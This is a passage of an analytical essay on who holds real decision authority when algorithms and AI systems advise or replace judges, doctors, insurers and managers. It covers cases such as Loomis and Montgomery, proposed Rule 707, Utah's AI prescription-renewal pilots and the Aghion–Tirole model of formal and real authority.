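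It is doubtful that judges can keep to these limits. Suppose two offenders differ only in their scores, and a judge diverts the low scorer to a treatment programme and sends the other to prison. The high scorer is in prison because of his score, even if the judge describes the scores only as a reason for leniency towards the other man. The law professor Christopher Slobogin said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely.

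Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that judges who consider risk scores must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. This would help defendants a little by giving them something specific to challenge on appeal. But a judge who has seen a score can't know what he would have decided without it. Researchers have measured the average effects of risk scores on judges, but those averages can't show how a score affected a particular case.

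Under the reasoning in *Mantovanelli*, the judge's ability to reject the score wouldn't be enough. Loomis would have a stronger case if he could show that the score was likely to dominate the judge's view of his risk. The remedy would be harder to devise, though, because COMPAS had no interviews for him to attend. He or an independent expert would need access to the program before sentencing.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

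Rule 702 applies to the testimony of a human expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. Furman's report gives the example of a face recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. A party in a civil case usually has to show only that such output is relevant and authentic, according to the National Law Review's *AI Forensic Tools* (2026), and the opponent can't cross-examine it.

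Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to the output itself. The rule-makers published a first version in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026 after mixed comments. Under the new draft, a party would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft commentary says a judge should usually find a result unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but studies showing a low error rate could overcome the problem.

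The rule would leave the division of authority as it is, with the judge deciding whether to admit the evidence and the jury deciding what it proves. The party opposing the evidence would gain a way to contest its reliability before trial. At trial, the judge could warn the jury not to assume that a result is reliable because a machine produced it. The rule would not have helped Loomis even in federal court, because most federal evidence rules don't apply to sentencing.

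No version of Rule 707 is in force. In May 2026, the committee decided not to send the redraft out for comment until it had heard from technology experts. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at the committee's October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

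There are reasonable objections to the rule. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports trial lawyers' concern that the published version could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts already accept routinely. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. But that cost can also hurt poor litigants without the rule, since a defendant may be unable to pay for an expert to challenge a face match that the prosecution introduced without one.

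Parties are also challenging human experts over their use of AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer hired by the manufacturer 3M after a fatal explosion in Houston. During pre-trial questioning, he handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later assigned 3M 30 per cent of the fault. In a separate case against Shell, a federal magistrate judge ordered an expert to disclose her prompts because they were part of her method, but the order is on hold while another judge reviews it. Prompts are useful evidence because they can show whether an expert asked the AI an open question or asked it to support a particular conclusion.

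### Judges and arbitrators who use AI

Judges can also use AI themselves. Under guidance that the judiciary of England and Wales updated in October 2025, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. The guidance accepts AI for tasks such as summarising long documents but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. Interim guidance for US federal courts from July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases.

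Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that month that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Lawyers in the cases had been able to spot the mistakes because a court order gives reasons and cites sources, unlike the accountants' bare figure in *Jones v Sherwood*.

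Parties are less well protected if AI influences a judge without leaving visible errors. The English guidance says that judges generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. If a judge asks a chatbot whether a dose of halothane was safe, she has in effect consulted an expert whom neither side can question, and the losing party may never find out that she did. Even if she takes personal responsibility for the answer, the problem in *Mantovanelli* remains. She could solve it by not asking the chatbot, or by showing both parties the question and answer before she rules.

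In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The system summarises the parties' claims, lets them check the summary, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can revise it, and issues the award. In a 2025 guideline, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators likewise says that arbitrators should not hand over their decision-making to AI.

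The human arbitrator has formal authority here, but how much he decides depends on how he reviews the drafts. The parties have their best chance to contest the result when they check the summary. US federal law lets courts set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident partiality, serious procedural misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, but not for an ordinary mistake of fact. A party could argue that an arbitrator who signed an AI draft unread had exceeded his powers, but would find it hard to prove that he had not read it.

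Companies could remove the human by naming an AI system as the expert in their contract. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause, but the reasoning in *Jones v Sherwood* seems to support it, because the duty to accept the figure comes from the contract. On that reasoning, if the system misread a sales ledger, its figure would bind both companies, however obvious the mistake, unless the contract made an exception. If the contract named a particular version and the supplier had replaced it with a newer one, the *Shell* case suggests that either company could reject the figure, even if the new version was more accurate. A company that lost money because of the system's mistake would probably also find it harder to recover its losses than if a human expert had been careless, since software suppliers commonly exclude liability for their systems' output.

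## How medicine divides the roles of doctor, patient and insurer

Patients and doctors now divide their work much as clients and lawyers do, but for most of medical history doctors decided both the treatment and how much the patient should know about it. The Hippocratic writings, which are ancient Greek medical texts, advise physicians to tell patients nothing about their condition, because many have got worse after hearing it. A third party often also has a say, since few patients pay the full cost of their treatment.

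### From the doctor's standard to the patient's

British doctors have long needed a patient's consent before they operate, but there was disagreement about how much they had to tell the patient first. Under the professional standard, from the 1957 case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper. In *Sidaway* (1985) the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, applied this standard to warnings about risk, with some qualifications. A judge could still find that a warning was obviously necessary. A doctor also had to answer truthfully if the patient asked about a specific risk, though this was little help to patients who didn't know enough to ask.

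This approach ended with the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a little over five feet tall, had diabetes and was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, with a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. This is an emergency for mother and child, but the risk of serious injury to the baby is much smaller, at about 1 in 500 for nerve damage in the arm and lower for brain damage.

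Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not tell her that the baby's shoulders might get stuck during the birth. She explained in court that if she warned diabetic patients about this risk, they would all ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. His oxygen supply was partly or completely cut off for 12 minutes, and he has cerebral palsy.

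The Scottish courts found for the health board because expert witnesses supported McLellan's decision not to mention the risk. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any material risk in the treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

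The second part of the test comes from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), in which an operation carried a very small risk of blinding a patient in her only good eye. A doctor who looked only at the percentage would have missed why the risk mattered so much to her.

The Supreme Court reasoned, much as Veatch had, that a patient may have non-medical reasons for running or avoiding a risk, so whether to mention the risk can't be a purely medical question. In a separate opinion, Lady Hale doubted that McLellan's general view of caesareans was a purely medical judgement. The Court also relied on McLellan's evidence to find that her silence had caused the injury. She had kept quiet because she expected patients to choose a caesarean if told of the risk, so the Court concluded that Montgomery would probably have chosen one.

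McLellan would also have offered a caesarean if she expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms, a threshold Montgomery never saw. Her estimate was 3.9 kilograms, but it was for a birth at 38 weeks, and she had arranged to induce labour five days after that. She accepted in court that using the right date would have put the estimate above the threshold. She also ignored the scan's 10 per cent margin of error, which gave a range of roughly 3.5 to 4.3 kilograms, because allowing for it would have meant operating on nearly every diabetic patient. A patient who knew the range could have decided for herself how much the upper end mattered.

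The UK Supreme Court considered several objections to its test. Some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear everything that might go wrong, and the Court allows them to decline the information. Consultations are short, but the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, already expected them to have this kind of discussion. The Court conceded that its test makes the outcome of lawsuits less predictable than the professional standard did, but judged this acceptable. It also held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by reciting technical facts that a patient can't follow and collecting her signature.

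### The doctor's list of reasonable treatments

*Montgomery* gave patients a right to hear about reasonable alternatives but did not settle who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023).

Mr McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in 2012 with chest pain, nausea and vomiting. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, considered whether he had pericarditis, an inflammation close to the heart, but his symptoms did not fit the standard diagnosis. When she saw him during a second admission, he said he had no pain, so she saw no reason to prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen and did not mention it. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that if she had told him about the drug, he would have taken it and lived. According to the expert evidence, some doctors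 would have prescribed it, but a responsible body of opinion supported Labinjoh.

The Court held unanimously that she had not been negligent, because the professional standard still determines which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. The judges gave the example of a doctor who identifies ten possible treatments and rules out six. If a responsible body of doctors would support that decision, the doctor need not mention those six. The doctor must explain the other four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and the option of no treatment if that is also reasonable.

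| Possible treatments | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reduced to four | The doctor | A responsible body of medical opinion supports the choice |
| Four reduced to one, or none | The patient | Her own values, once she knows the material risks |

The patient has the final say over the treatments on the doctor's list, much as the hiring manager could choose any of the 150 applicants the software let through. The judges gave good reasons for this arrangement. Otherwise, doctors would have to describe treatments they consider inappropriate, patients would have too much to take in, and doctors would not know in advance what the law required.

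Still, ruling out a treatment can involve the kind of value judgement that *Montgomery* gave to patients. Suppose an operation has a 5 per cent chance of curing a dying patient and would probably ruin the weeks she has left. Her doctor may call it unreasonable because the odds are poor, while she might accept those odds for the chance to see a grandchild born. If a responsible body of doctors would leave the operation off the list of options, the law of negligence doesn't oblige her doctor to mention it. Another doctor could lawfully offer it. A second opinion would therefore help her, but she would need some reason to suspect that her first doctor had left out an option.

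### When the patient does not decide

Patients do not always choose even from the doctor's list. In England the main exceptions are as follows.

| Situation | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency in which the patient can't communicate | The doctor treating her | Nobody can ask her, and waiting could kill or injure her |
| The patient lacks the mental capacity to choose | Whoever is responsible for the treatment, a person with legal power to act for her, or a judge | She can't understand or weigh the information |
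| She wants a treatment that the doctor considers inappropriate | The doctor | Consent permits a doctor to act but doesn't compel her |
| The treatment is too scarce or too expensive | The health service | Giving it to one patient leaves less for the others |

The emergency exception doesn't apply to someone who is awake, understands the choice and refuses. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can also refuse life-saving treatment, such as a transfusion, in advance. The refusal binds her doctors if she later becomes unable to decide, provided that it is in writing, signed and witnessed.

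If a patient without capacity has left no such instruction, the Act requires whoever decides for her to act in her best interests and to consider her past wishes, beliefs and values. The Act also prevents doctors from treating an unwise choice as proof of incapacity, which they could otherwise do to overrule patients who disagreed with them.

In *Burke v General Medical Council* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that a patient cannot insist on treatment that his doctor thinks is not clinically indicated. The patient can still refuse treatment. In *Braidwood*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services has a similar power to veto but not to order.

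When resources are scarce, the decision about treatment passes from the doctor and patient to whoever controls the budget. In 1995 a health authority in Cambridge declined to pay £75,000 to treat a ten-year-old girl with leukaemia, known in court as Child B, whose doctors thought further treatment was unlikely to work. Her father challenged the refusal, but the Court of Appeal would not overturn it because the judges did not think a court could decide how best to divide a limited budget among patients it had not heard from. Non-medical staff make many such decisions, as the UK Supreme Court noted in *Montgomery*. A patient can challenge them under public law, but usually has to show that the authority used an unlawful procedure or reasoned badly, which is harder than showing that the treatment would help.

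Doctors may also withhold information about a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. The Supreme Court warned doctors not to use this exception to prevent a choice they disapprove of, so the exception would not have helped McLellan.

### The insurer as a third decider

An American health insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment, usually by asking whether it is medically necessary, but has no power to forbid it. Still, a patient who can't afford a nursing home without insurance will probably leave when the payments stop, so the insurer may have real authority over her care even though its formal authority covers only payment.

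Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went to a nursing home to recover. UnitedHealth insured him through Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. According to his family, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and they paid for his care until he died the following year. His estate and other families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). The case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care by comparing them with earlier patients.

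The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimates in place of doctors' judgement, and that it told employees to keep nursing home stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. For a single 20-day stay, that margin would be about five hours, which leaves no room for judgement. If the target was an average across many patients, an employee could extend one stay by shortening another. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

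The families also allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and they call this the tool's error rate. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the error rate across all denials, because the families also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal about 20 and win 18, and the other 9,980 could be mostly wrong or mostly right. The low number of appeals is more worrying than the reversals, because a denial that nobody contests takes effect even if it is wrong.

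The main ruling in the case contains no finding that supports these allegations. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed the families to pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had described coverage decisions as the work of clinical staff and physicians. The surviving contract claim therefore depends on who actually made those decisions, and Tunheim could let it proceed without ruling on whether the tool was accurate.

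The evidence on denial rates is firmer. In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during this period, but other changes could have contributed to the increase.

### Laws that reserve denials to clinicians

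California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to review claims but not to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law passed in 2025 and effective from mid-2026 requires a medical director to review such denials personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

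State laws like these have little force over Medicare Advantage, which is regulated mainly by the federal government. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use software to predict the length of a patient's stay but cannot end the patient's care based on that prediction alone.

The Californian rule sensibly treats approvals and denials differently. An insurer may let software approve claims without a human, since a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial may deprive a patient of treatment. How much the rule protects patients depends on what the clinician does before signing a denial, and the best-known evidence on that is discouraging. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied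 more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna disputed the report, saying the software was a simple sorting tool that matched tests with diagnoses, not AI. It also said the software was used after patients had had the tests, so nobody went without care. Both points may be true, though a patient could still get a bill. The 1.2-second figure shows that a licensed doctor can sign a denial after almost no review. SB 1120 requires the doctor to consider the patient's circumstances, which nobody could do that quickly. But it sets no minimum review time, and a regulator would need the insurer's internal records to discover a breach.

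### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic devices;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
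- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

A program can qualify if it reads a patient's record, suggests a blood thinner and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion. A program that reports a 70 per cent risk of stroke without explanation can't qualify, and neither can one that reads a brain scan, even with a full explanation.

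The fourth condition falls between the formal and functional tests that courts apply. The doctor must be able to see why the software recommends what it does, so the power to refuse a recommendation is not enough. But the software can qualify for the FDA exemption even if she never reviews those reasons. Software for urgent decisions will usually fail the condition, since a doctor with seconds to act has no time to review them.

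The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is reasonable in one respect, because the old rule gave developers a reason to add options that no doctor would choose. However, under the new policy the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. A doctor who sees one recommendation has to think of the alternatives herself before she can tell her patient about them.

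Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) argue in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that decision-support software is already a decision-maker alongside the doctor. They point out that an X-ray records the patient's condition and leaves the doctor to interpret it, while the software combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and gives an answer that she could follow without further thought. But an answer she could follow in this way is still a recommendation, and more has to happen before it becomes a decision.

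In their example, a clinic buys software that outperforms its doctors, tells them to check its outputs instead of assessing patients fully, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. Most of the doctors would end up accepting whatever the software suggested. The same program could satisfy the FDA's fourth condition both in this clinic and in one that allowed half an hour per patient, because the condition applies to the software and not to the doctor's schedule.

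Giorgetti and colleagues also worry about who is held liable for mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including medical devices, but gives little detail on how to make it effective. A doctor who has no time to check may become what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for errors by the software's designers or by the hospital that arranged the work. Giorgetti and colleagues don't propose a formula for dividing liability, but the principle that it should follow actual control seems right, and applying it would give hospitals a reason to allow time for checking.

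### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers her to an eye specialist or tells her to return for another test in 12 months.

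In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse the results of 819 people.

| | Software refers the patient | Software clears the patient |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no disease (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

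A specialist examines the 65 people referred unnecessarily and can correct the error, but the 25 people with missed disease go home without anyone else judging their images, so for them the software's output is the decision. Whether this is acceptable depends on the alternative. If the patients would otherwise see a specialist every year, missing one case in eight is a serious drawback. But many people with diabetes skip that examination, and for them the software detects disease that would have gone unnoticed.

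The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software does not look for other eye diseases such as glaucoma. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the system's performance when clinics use it as authorised, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has favoured this arrangement since 2019 because it considers the developer of an autonomous system best placed to manage the risk of misdiagnosis. Otherwise, a family doctor who never sees the images would be liable for a diagnosis she didn't make and isn't trained to check.

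### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further and allowed software to authorise treatment. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that it excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injectables, and that each renewal costs $4. The system checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

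In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refills, the doctor's role shrinks in three phases. Under the contract, according to Healthesystems, a physician reviews the renewals of the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy, and in the last phase there is only a monthly review. However, Doctronic plans to sample 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI's output is a draft in the first phase and a decision from the second phase on, because a review after the patient has collected the drug can only correct the next prescription or limit the harm from this one.

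The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the launch. Fierce Healthcare gives results for the first five months, which come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians. For every 100 requests, the results are roughly as follows.

| The AI's output | Physicians agreed | Physicians did not |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6, where the first reviewer wanted more information |
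| Don't renew, pass to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9, which they considered overcautious |

Doctronic sent the renewals that the first reviewers had questioned to a second physician. In 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, at least one physician found the approval appropriate, up from 91 per cent after the first review. This procedure could only raise the figure, because the second physician did not see the renewals the first had accepted, some of which she might have questioned. The reviewers were also checking the system's recommendations instead of deciding blind, so their agreement is a following rate. The state has begun an independent review, which could fix this by including some blind decisions.

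Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious cases. Moving the threshold this way could spare some of those 9 patients a delay, but it might also add to the 2 or so requests in 100 that the AI would have approved and neither reviewer accepted. Both risks fall on patients, while the company earns its fee from renewals, so there is a good case for requiring state approval of any such change.

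About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no reports of serious safety incidents. Disagreements between the AI and physicians ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found vulnerabilities when they tried to manipulate the system, and the office had no robust evidence yet that the pilot was benefiting patients.

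### Who answers for the renewals

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members, mostly physicians, had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the medicine still works. Doctronic had told the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, or by asking standard questions.

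Both descriptions could be accurate, one of good practice and the other of common practice. If so, the AI may do no worse than a hurried doctor and still leave patients for years on a drug they should have stopped. Checking whether the AI agrees with hurried doctors wouldn't reveal this problem.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal and the state could modify or cancel the programme if it proved unsafe. It also reminded the Board that its role was advisory. Officials may decline advice, but in this case they had made their original decision without asking for it. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

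The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, divides responsibility in an unusual way. The state agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for these renewals, as long as the company keeps to the safeguards. It gave similar protection to any provider who works for Doctronic and relies on the AI only as the "named prescriber", without dealing with the patient. A doctor's name can therefore appear on a renewal she did not consider, and the licensing authority will not discipline her for it.

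This avoids making the doctor absorb liability for the system's errors, but her name misleads anyone who takes it to mean she assessed the patient. Injured patients keep their existing legal remedies, and the company must cover any claims against the state agencies involved. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A patient who sues would probably still need an expert to say what a careful physician would have done, and courts have yet to decide how that standard applies to software.

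In September 2026 Utah extended the idea from renewals to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults whose acne is not severe. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the app's recommendations in real cases.

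Nolla's system can only choose from treatment pathways approved in advance, which limits the harm it can do. It also means that the designers of the pathways ruled out treatments for all patients before any of them opened the app, whereas a doctor who follows *McCulloch* rules out treatments for one patient after examining him.

The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. The exemption for decision support seems unlikely to apply, because the app analyses photographs of the face and, after the first 100 patients, no professional reviews its reasons before it prescribes. When the Doctronic pilot began, the FDA declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its remit. If the FDA decides that either system is within its remit, Utah's waiver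 will not protect the company behind it.

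## How organisations assign decision rights

The law settles much of what a judge or a doctor may decide. Managers in a company or an army have more freedom to divide decisions among themselves, and many have followed the doctrine of line and staff. Line managers run the organisation's main work, such as manufacturing or fighting, and give orders down a chain of command. Staff specialists, such as lawyers, accountants and planners, advise them. A company lawyer can tell the factory manager that a new process is probably illegal, but only the manager or a superior can stop it.

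Many organisations make an exception for safety officers, letting them halt a production line because an accident could happen while people argued about whether to stop it. The doctrine also does not specify how much work the staff should finish before the manager sees any of it, which can matter more than who gives the orders.

### Completed staff work

In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, Lerch (1942) told US Army staff officers to bring their chief a finished solution, which the chief "merely approves or disapproves". An officer may consult other staff officers but should not ask the chief about details, however hard the problem is. The officer studies the alternatives, chooses the best one and usually submits a single document for signature, with no covering explanation.

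This saves the chief a lot of time. If a problem brought in pieces takes up two hours of the chief's week, and a finished letter takes five minutes to read, the chief gains about 19 hours over ten problems. Lerch accepted that the staff might have to work harder, but thought the chief's freedom was worth it. He also expected officers to find it easier to get good ideas adopted.

The practice also gives the staff real authority, meaning effective control over the decision. The chief sees only one option, so he can't choose any that the officer discarded. He can reject the letter, but then he has no plan. If he needs one by tomorrow, he may sign a letter he would have written differently.

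As a final test, Lerch told officers to ask themselves whether they would sign the paper and stake their professional reputation on it. This should catch careless work, but it is less useful when the officer and the chief want different things, because an officer can sincerely stake his reputation on a plan that serves the wrong priority. A chief who suspects this can ask for the second-best option and why the officer rejected it, which takes a few more minutes.

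U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command's *Staff Writing* states that staff members called action officers submit recommendations "that when approved become decisions". A letter drafted by an AI system likewise becomes a decision when someone approves it, but the system has no reputation to lose.

### A product decision under RAPID

The consultancy Bain & Company has a scheme called RAPID that assigns the parts of a decision to named people. Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko of Bain presented it in *Who Has the D?*, a 2006 Harvard Business Review article. The letters stand for recommend, agree, perform, input and decide, but people do not act in that order.

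| Role | Who holds it | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The product manager | Collects the facts and proposes a launch in May at €49 |
| Input | The heads of sales and the factory | Tell him that shops want a cheaper model and that the factory can make 20,000 by May |
| Agree | The head of product safety | Must approve the proposal before it goes forward, and objects that the handle gets too hot |
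| Decide | The managing director | Chooses whether to launch, and commits the company |
| Perform | The factory and the German sales team | Make and sell the kettle |

The product manager must listen to the head of sales but can keep the €49 price. He can't overrule the head of safety. The two have to negotiate a change, such as a new handle, and if they fail, the managing director settles the dispute. Rogers and Blenko recommend giving the power to agree to few people, since each of them can hold up the proposal, and the power to decide to only one.

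A company that fills in this table will probably have fewer arguments about who was supposed to decide. But the table records only formal authority, so it doesn't show whether the managing director studies the product manager's proposals closely or just approves them. If she knows nothing about the German market and approves everything he sends her, he has most of the real authority.

### The adviser's share of decisions

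*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how real authority depends on information. A principal has the right to decide, and an agent advises her. At the kettle maker, the managing director is the principal and the product manager is the agent, and they have to choose one of several designs. Some designs would lose so much money that neither would choose a design without information about it.

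The managing director and the product manager both investigate what every design would earn. She learns this with probability *E*, and he learns it with probability *e*. If she is informed, she launches the design she likes best, whatever he proposes. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than launching nothing. If neither is informed, the company launches nothing.

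Suppose she is busy, so *E* is 0.2, while he works on kettles all day and *e* is 0.9.

| Who is informed | Probability | Who settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The managing director, whether or not the product manager is | 0.2 | The managing director |
| Only the product manager | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | The product manager |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Nobody |

The adviser therefore has real authority in (1 − *E*)*e*, or 72 per cent, of cases, although he has no right to decide any of them.

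How often she overrules him would be a poor measure of this. Both are informed in 18 cases out of 100. If they like the same design half the time, she will approve nine of his proposals in those cases because she has reached the same answer herself. She would then approve 81 of his 90 proposals, but he would have settled only the 72 on which she was uninformed. Aghion and Tirole also point out that a subordinate who expects a rejection may never make the proposal, so a lack of overrulings can also mean that the boss is firmly in control.

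In this model, it is sensible for the managing director to approve a proposal she doesn't understand, because the adviser's preferred proposal never harms her on average. If the adviser might gain from a design that would bankrupt the company, she would be foolish to approve his proposal uninformed. Rubber-stamping is therefore justified in the model only when she has good grounds for thinking that his interests are close enough to hers.

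### Interests and effort

Suppose the managing director's favourite design would earn £1 million and the product manager's favourite would earn, on average, a fraction α of that. The higher α is, the more their interests overlap. If she keeps the right to decide, the expected profit in millions is

*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

If she gives him the right, he launches his favourite whenever he is informed, and takes her suggestion when only she is informed. The expected profit is then

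*e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves *Ee*(1 − α). The product *Ee* is the chance that both are informed, which is 0.18 here. Who holds the right makes no difference in the other 82 per cent of cases. She loses £18,000 by giving the right away if α is 0.9, and £126,000 if α is 0.3.

This calculation favours the managing director keeping the right to decide, but it assumes that the product manager works equally hard either way. When she can overrule him, his research is wasted whenever she is informed and prefers another design. When he has the right to decide, he can always use what he learns. Aghion and Tirole show that delegation therefore increases the agent's effort. Suppose he reaches 0.9 only when he can decide, and 0.6 when she can.

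| Average profit from his favourite | She keeps the right (*e* = 0.6) | He has the right (*e* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| £900,000 | £632,000 | £830,000 |
| £300,000 | £344,000 | £290,000 |

In the first row, she should delegate because the extra research is worth more than the loss of control. In the second row, she should keep the right to decide because he would use the research mainly to serve himself. The figures leave out the value of her own time, which is another reason to delegate.

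A boss can also encourage initiative without giving up the right to decide, for example by supervising so many people that she has no time to interfere. Aghion and Tirole conclude that in their model a firm always benefits from overloading its managers somewhat, since a boss who merely promises not to interfere will break the promise when she sees something worth changing. Urgency has a similar effect. If a rival's product will make the kettle obsolete in six months, waiting for her to investigate does more harm, so she is more likely to approve the proposal after a quick look.

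More checking can improve behaviour rather than reduce effort when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. This applies to part of the work of the finance clerk who approves invoices. The product manager, by contrast, has to discover which kettle would sell, and frequent overruling makes that work less rewarding.

### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed adviser either makes a proposal or doesn't, but real advisers also exaggerate. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) considers a boss who can't verify what a better-informed agent tells her, and compares asking him for advice with letting him decide.

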